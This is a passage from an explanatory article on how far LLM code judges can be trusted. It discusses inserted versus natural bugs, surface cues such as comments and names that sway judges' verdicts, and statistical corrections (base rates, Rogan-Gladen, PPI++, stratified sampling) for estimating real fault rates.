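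| Bugs in the second stage | Misuse: precision | Misuse: recall | Operators: precision | Operators: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Real | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

The real bugs improved all four figures, even though they were nominally of the same types as the inserted ones. "Wrong operator" covers both a random swap by a script and a programmer's confusion of two operators, but these can occur in different places and look different in context. A benchmark can therefore be unrealistic even if it has the right proportion of each defect type.

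Choosing the inserted bugs more cleverly solves only part of the problem. He and colleagues also tested BugLab, which trains one model to select bugs that challenge the detector. With one type of neural network, this raised recall on real variable misuses from 36% to 51%. But precision fell slightly, to just over 1%, which implies that the detector was flagging about 24% of correct functions instead of 15%. Some of the gain in recall therefore probably came from issuing more warnings.

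The 56% fall in recall isn't a reliable forecast for code judges, because it was measured on small models that had learned what a bug looks like from inserted examples, while a general language model has seen a lot of naturally faulty code. The risk of missing natural defects is greater if developers fine-tune a judge on a benchmark's inserted defects or adjust its prompt until it does well on them. Its score on more defects of the same kind would then be a poor measure of how well it detects natural ones.

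### Similarity to the reference program

The way a benchmark is built can also make a program's score predictable without any assessment of its quality. This may happen in AXIOMBench because its 5-point programs include the reference programs. ChrF++, CodeBLEU and edit similarity all give a reference program the highest possible similarity, since it is being compared with itself.

This might explain why the three similarity metrics were, surprisingly, better than the language-model judges at separating 5-point programs from working programs with quality flaws. The metrics had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.25 to 0.33, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 for the judges. Wang and colleagues conclude that such metrics remain the most robust way to assess code quality, but they don't test whether the metrics were simply detecting the reference programs.

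A few unaltered reference programs would be enough to produce the result. AXIOMBench has 257 programs with a score of 5 and 724 with a score of 3 or 4. If 30 of the 257 were unaltered reference programs, and a metric gave the top score to those 30 and nothing else, its MCC would be 0.30, even though it missed the other 227 excellent programs and measured nothing about quality. Giving the top score to the same 30 programs would yield an MCC of only 0.12 for predicting whether a program works. That fits the published pattern, in which the similarity metrics did worse than the judges on functional correctness.

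The calculation shows that the explanation is possible, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many unaltered reference programs the benchmark contains. A real metric would also give top scores to some lightly damaged programs, so more than 30 references would be needed to reach the same MCC. A more favourable explanation is that distance from the reference may partly reflect how much damage the edits did, since most damaged programs were made from a good one through a series of edits.

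That explanation still wouldn't make the metrics useful for judging ordinary code. A developer's new function has no existing ideal version that it was derived from, and a good function will be far from any reference that uses a different algorithm.

The metrics' advantage may come from the way the benchmark was built. Wang and colleagues could check this with the existing data by removing the unaltered reference programs and recalculating the MCC to see whether the advantage disappears. A stricter check would compare each program with an independently written solution.

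The language-model judges don't receive the reference program, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such programs may have been in the judges' training data. They argue that the damaged versions reduce the problem because they are new. But if the only familiar programs are among the top-scoring ones, a judge could use familiarity as a clue to the score. The judges' poor results on code quality suggest that they made little use of this clue, though a future judge that has memorized more programs might rely on it.

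### Names, comments and unused code

Some perturbation rules change features that can sway a judge regardless of whether the code works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured such effects on 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginner programming contests. They covered five languages, and half were correct. Moon and colleagues removed the original comments, then made six kinds of change that don't affect what the program does. The table shows how GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs changed.

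| Change | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment that says "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comment that implies an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Comment that implies a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments that describe a different task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| One function added that never runs | 77.7% | 67.2% |

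Comments describing a different task had the largest effect. On Java, they lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs by 26.7 percentage points. All six judges in the study were vulnerable to some of the changes. These models are now old, but the 2026 version of CodeJudgeBench found the same weakness in its judges.

Moon and colleagues looked more closely at names in the Python programs, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Single-letter names made the judge less likely to call a program correct, while random names of two or more letters made it more likely, and the effect grew with length.

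One of AXIOM's rules replaces descriptive names with single letters and has a ceiling of 4. If every rule is equally likely to apply, this rule changed about 19% of the programs with a target of 4, 4 to 6% of those with lower targets, and none of those with a target of 5. Single-letter names would then be more common among AXIOMBench's working programs than among its broken ones. A judge is right to mark down these names when assessing readability, but doing so when assessing whether a program works makes it reject working programs. This may add slightly to the judges' apparent harshness, but the rule affects too few programs to explain much of it.

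Another rule with a ceiling of 4 adds code that can never run. Moon and colleagues made a similar change by adding functions that the program never calls. With eight of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, but rejected only 47% of the faulty ones, down from 64%. Here the padding lowers the true score but makes the judge more likely to accept the code. A benchmark that included many such programs would penalise judges that prefer long code, even if they were good at finding bugs.

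Comments could also reveal inserted defects. For example, a model might damage a function that removes punctuation from phone numbers but leave the comment "keep only the digits" in place. A judge could notice the mismatch without understanding the task. When a model misunderstands a task, its comments are more likely to reflect the same mistake as its code. Nobody has measured how often AXIOMBench's comments contradict its code.

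Asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced these effects only modestly. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, the average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on faulty programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Its accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

### Checks for benchmark makers

Benchmark makers can compare their inserted defects with models' natural failures on the same tasks. They would ask several current models for ordinary solutions and keep the ones that fail the tests. Reviewers who don't know where each program came from would then sort both sets by type of defect, such as boundary mistakes, misread requirements and wrong algorithms. About 200 natural failures are enough to estimate the share of each type to within about seven percentage points. If wrong algorithms account for 40% of the natural failures and 10% of the inserted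 defects, the makers know to insert more wrong algorithms.

The comparison should also cover behaviour, because a category like "wrong operator" can hide important differences. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses three measures that would suit this purpose: whether the tests that expose real bugs also catch the inserted ones, what share of the inserted faults are coupled to real bugs, and the Ochiai coefficient. These measures work poorly when programs fail completely. A program that crashes on a missing import and one that uses the wrong algorithm may both fail every test. Their sets of failing tests are then identical, which gives an Ochiai coefficient of 1, although a judge would find the crash much easier to spot.

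The benchmark's makers can train a simple classifier to distinguish inserted from natural defects, using features such as program length, average name length, number of comments and counts of common words. All versions of a task's programs have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier can succeed by recognising the task. If the test data has equal numbers of both kinds of defect, an accuracy near 50% means that these features don't separate them. An accuracy of 90% means that the two kinds differ in some obvious way, and the features that help the classifier most would show where to look.

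The same models should write both sets, because otherwise the classifier may only be detecting which model wrote the code. The sets may also contain different types of defect, which could raise the classifier's accuracy, so the makers should repeat the test within each type. A second classifier could predict the true score from the same surface features, without access to the task. If a judge does no better than this classifier, its results don't show that it can assess code.

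The most direct check is to run the same judges on inserted and natural defects and report the results separately. Both kinds should come from the same tasks and have the same true scores, so that a difference in detection doesn't just reflect a difference in severity. It takes about 290 programs of each kind to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%. The benchmark's makers should also include natural working programs to measure false alarms, since a judge might reject edited code more readily whether or not it works.

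If judges catch 85% of the inserted defects and 65% of the natural ones but rank in the same order on both, the benchmark can still help a developer choose a judge, but not estimate how many defects that judge will miss. If the rankings differ, the inserted defects are a poor basis even for choosing a judge.

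## From a balanced benchmark to the error rates of real use

A balanced benchmark would not resemble the code a judge evaluates in real use, even if its defects were realistic. Half of the programs in AXIOMBench are faulty, but the share in a company's own code may be much lower, which changes how much people can trust a judge's warnings.

Suppose a judge flags 80% of faulty programs and wrongly flags 20% of working ones. If 500 of 1,000 programs are faulty, the judge gives 400 correct warnings and 100 false ones, so 80% of its warnings are right. If only 70 are faulty, the same proportion as in the invented benchmark, it flags 56 of those and 186 of the 930 working programs. Only 23% of its warnings are then right, although its error rates are the same.

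| Faulty programs | Programs flagged | Warnings that are right | Faulty programs among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% | 6% |
| 7% | 24.2% | 23% | 2% |
| 1% | 20.6% | 4% | 0.3% |

Consider a judge that catches 80% of faulty programs when 7% of all programs are faulty. For 80% of its warnings to be correct, it could flag at most 1.5% of the working programs.

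At the other extreme, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tests models only on functions that have a security flaw. Every warning is then right, so precision is 100% whatever the model does, as the paper points out. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), researchers checked 621 warnings from real projects by hand and found that 197, or 32%, were right. That figure covers conventional analysis tools as well as language models.

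The share of bad responses in a test set can change which of two judges looks better. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, and a higher F1. If half the responses broke the rule and both judges kept their error rates, A would have higher accuracy, about 81% against 75%, and a higher F1.

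Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the mix and favours A. That suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. But A also raises 64 more false alarms while catching 16 more violations. For someone who has to deal with the warnings, A is the better judge only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

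### Reweighting the scores

The judge's two rates, 80% and 20%, are averages over programs of different quality, so benchmark makers should report the share of programs the judge flags at each true score. Users can then recalculate the averages for their own code. The table gives invented rates that average 80% for faulty programs and 20% for working ones when all six scores are equally common. The third column divides 1,000 programs among the scores according to the invented benchmark's distribution.

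| True score | Share flagged | Programs in use | Warnings in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 30% | 80 | 24 |
| 4 | 20% | 250 | 50 |
| 5 | 10% | 600 | 60 |

In real use, this judge catches 46 of the 70 faulty programs, or 66%, compared with 80% on the balanced benchmark, because the faulty programs that were easy to catch are gone. It wrongly flags 14% of the working programs, compared with 20% on the benchmark, because most of them are excellent. It gives 180 warnings in total, and 26% of them are correct.

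Weighting each program in the benchmark gives the same result, if the weight is the expected share of programs with that score in use divided by their share in the benchmark. A program that scores 5 then counts 3.6 times, and one that scores 1 counts 0.12 times. Heavy weights magnify sampling error. AXIOMBench has 257 programs with a score of 5, and if a judge flags 10% of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 14%. With that uncertainty alone, such programs could produce between about 41 and 86 warnings per 1,000 programs in use.

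Reweighting requires an estimate of the mix of scores in real use, and it can't supply results for scores missing from the benchmark. It also assumes that programs with the same score are equally easy to judge in the benchmark and in real use. If natural defects in programs that score 2 are harder to spot than inserted ones, the 60% in the table is too high for real use, and reweighting can't correct it.

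### Recovering the true share of faulty code

A team that doesn't know how much of its code is faulty can estimate the share from the judge's warnings. The calculation needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of faulty programs it flags) and its specificity (the share of working programs it passes). The flagged programs are a mixture of the two kinds:

flagged = sensitivity × share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share)

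Solving for the share of faulty programs gives

share = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge flags 24.2% of the programs, and both of its rates are 0.8. The share is therefore (0.242 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.042 / 0.6, or 7%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. The formula doesn't include the share of faulty programs in the benchmark, so error rates measured on a balanced set can be used for code with few faults. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the share of correct answers at 50% in the new data and varied it from 25 to 75% in the labelled data, and the formula's estimates stayed unbiased.

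Another test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and human votes on a random 10% of them were used to estimate its error rates. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

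The intervals are wide because the formula divides every sampling error by the denominator, which is 0.6 here. If a team measures the judge's rates on 100 faulty and 100 working programs, then runs it on 1,000 new ones, the estimate of 7% has a margin of about 13 points either way. With all of AXIOMBench as the labelled set and 10,000 new programs, the margin is still about four points. If reviewers labelled 200 randomly chosen new programs without using a judge, the margin would be 3.5 points.

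Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than using the same number of human labels directly on the new data. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the programs are faulty. Under the same condition, both must exceed about 94.5% when 7% are faulty. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. The comparison is more favourable to the judge when the labels already exist in a benchmark.

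### When the error rates don't carry over

The formula fails if the judge's error rates are different on the new code. Suppose again that 7% of the programs are faulty, and that the team assumes 80% for both rates:

- If the judge actually passes 85% of the working programs, it flags 19.6% of all programs, and the formula gives a share just below zero.
- If it passes only 75% of them, the formula gives 15%, twice the true share.
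- If it catches only 60% of the faulty programs because natural defects are harder to spot, the formula gives 4.7%.

Errors in specificity do the most damage when faults are rare, because most of the programs are working ones.

A change in the mix of scores can have the same effect. The judge in the table above flags 18% of the programs in use, which the formula converts to −3%, even though its rate at each score hasn't changed. With the reweighted rates of 66% and 86%, the formula gives 7% again. Lee and colleagues also describe a version of the formula for more than two grades, which would avoid this problem if the judge gives graded scores.

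The rates can also depend on the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues found, and on which model wrote the code, as results on CodeJudgeBench showed. So it is risky to compare two generators using a single pair of error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which such a comparison favored the less accurate model. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts placed it 12.7 points behind Qwen. The formula with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. The formula's denominator, which is near 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

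Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, along with the difference between models and its interval. An interval that includes zero is reassuring but not conclusive. In mathematics, the interval included zero, but the formula put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

Researchers don't always have the data for this check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers to estimate how many pairs are similar. In testing, its judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. None of those test pairs came from two human reviewers, so the paper describes using the same rates for such pairs as plausible but untested.

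### Labelling a sample of the new code

Prediction-powered inference estimates the share of faulty code using the judge's errors on the new code, rather than error rates from a benchmark. Reviewers label a random sample of the new code, measure how far the judge overcounts faults in it, and subtract that overcount from the share of all the new code that the judge flags. If the judge flags 24.2% of the sample and reviewers find that 7% is faulty, the overcount is 17.2 points.

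The labelled programs must have the same mix of faulty and correct code as the rest. On an evenly divided benchmark, half the programs are faulty and the example judge flags half, so the overcount is zero. The method would then leave the estimate for the new code at 24.2%, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the formula's 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless for estimating a win rate. The intervals from PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less influence when it is less informative,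 averaged 27 to 30 points.

But the judges contributed little. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, and a standard interval from those labels alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The example judge would also contribute little, since with 7% of programs faulty, PPI++ would reduce the number of labels needed by at most about 13%. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, which was too high.

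### Sampling by score range

A middle way is to choose programs for human review based on the judge's scores. The judge has already scored every program, so the team knows exactly how common each score range is and can weight the results to match.

In the example, reviewers might label 100 of the programs the judge flagged and 100 of those it passed. They would expect to find about 23 faulty programs in the first group and 2 in the second. Weighting these rates by the shares of programs flagged and passed (24.2% and 75.8%) gives an estimated overall fault rate of about 7%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points instead of the 3.5 from a random sample of 200. The reviewers also see about 25 faulty programs instead of 14, and they learn how often the judge's warnings are right.

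*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) checks a code judge on a sample spread across score ranges. The benchmark has 1,800 code-completion tasks based on patterns in Microsoft's usage data. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each completion from 0 to 10 for relevance and helpfulness without running it. Three people independently scored the sample of 450 completions, 75 in each of six languages, which also covered different models and kinds of task.

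The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average human score, ranging from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. The two scores differed by more than two points in 50 cases (11%). The judge scored the code too high in 31 of these. In 19 of those 31, it missed a subtle error such as a wrong boundary or variable, and in the other 12 it rewarded code that went beyond the task. It scored the code too low in the remaining 19 cases, mostly because it required fuller documentation than the reviewers did.

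The 11% disagreement rate applies to a sample spread across score ranges, rather than one that reflects how often each range usually occurs. Estimating the rate for all completions would require the number of disagreements in each range and the share of all completions that fall in it. The correlation of 0.81 may also be lower for code whose scores lie close together, because a narrower range of scores tends to reduce correlation (range restriction). In an earlier step, Kumarappan and colleagues used sampling weights to estimate how common different kinds of completion were, because their sample overrepresented difficult ones.

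Good overall agreement can also hide a failure on one model's code. The judge gave Mistral Medium 3.5's C# completions an average of 9.26, although none passed the tests and their similarity to the reference code was 0.00. Helpful code can fail a strict test, but a similarity of zero suggests that something went wrong in the output, its processing or the scoring. If the 75 C# completions in the human check were divided evenly among the nine models, only about eight came from this one.

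### Balanced or natural

Wang and colleagues argue that benchmark makers should control the quality of the programs, because otherwise a judge may see almost no programs at the lower quality levels. Collot and colleagues call a balanced set ideal for measuring a judge, since it provides enough examples of both classes. A natural sample may also lack variety. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), harmless samples heavily outnumber vulnerable ones in most datasets, and a few types of vulnerability dominate.

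The case for a natural mix is that it reflects how often users encounter errors. If 7% of a developer's programs are faulty, the developer has to deal with 186 false alarms per 1,000 programs, whatever the judge's precision on a balanced set. The same review warns that synthetic data may oversimplify real conditions. A natural sample keeps the defects, comments and coding styles that developers see, and it doesn't devote a sixth of the test to programs written for another task.

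However, a natural mix of correct and faulty programs is specific to one generator and one set of tasks. The models tested on DevBench failed 56 to 82% of the time. At those rates, 84 to 95% of the example judge's warnings would be correct. If a company moved to a better generator and its share of faulty programs fell from 7 to 2%, the share of correct warnings would drop from 23 to 8%. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to stay about the same after such a change, provided the new faults are similar in kind.

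A balanced benchmark is better for comparing judges across the whole scale, because it shows where each judge fails without requiring thousands of programs.

The score at which a team should accept code depends on what share of its programs are faulty. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, and half of those a judge scores 3 are faulty. In code where 7% of programs are faulty, only 7% of those scored 3 would be. A team that considers a missed fault ten times as bad as an unnecessary review should review any program with more than a 9% chance of being faulty. It would therefore review every program scored 3 if it relied on the benchmark's figures, but accept them if it used figures for its own code. Wang and colleagues warn against accepting code on raw scores, such as anything above 3, without calibrating the judge first.

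To estimate a failure rate, the team needs people to label a sample of its own code, chosen at random or by the judge's score. A balanced benchmark can help it pick the judge, but the team has to collect new labels when the generator changes.
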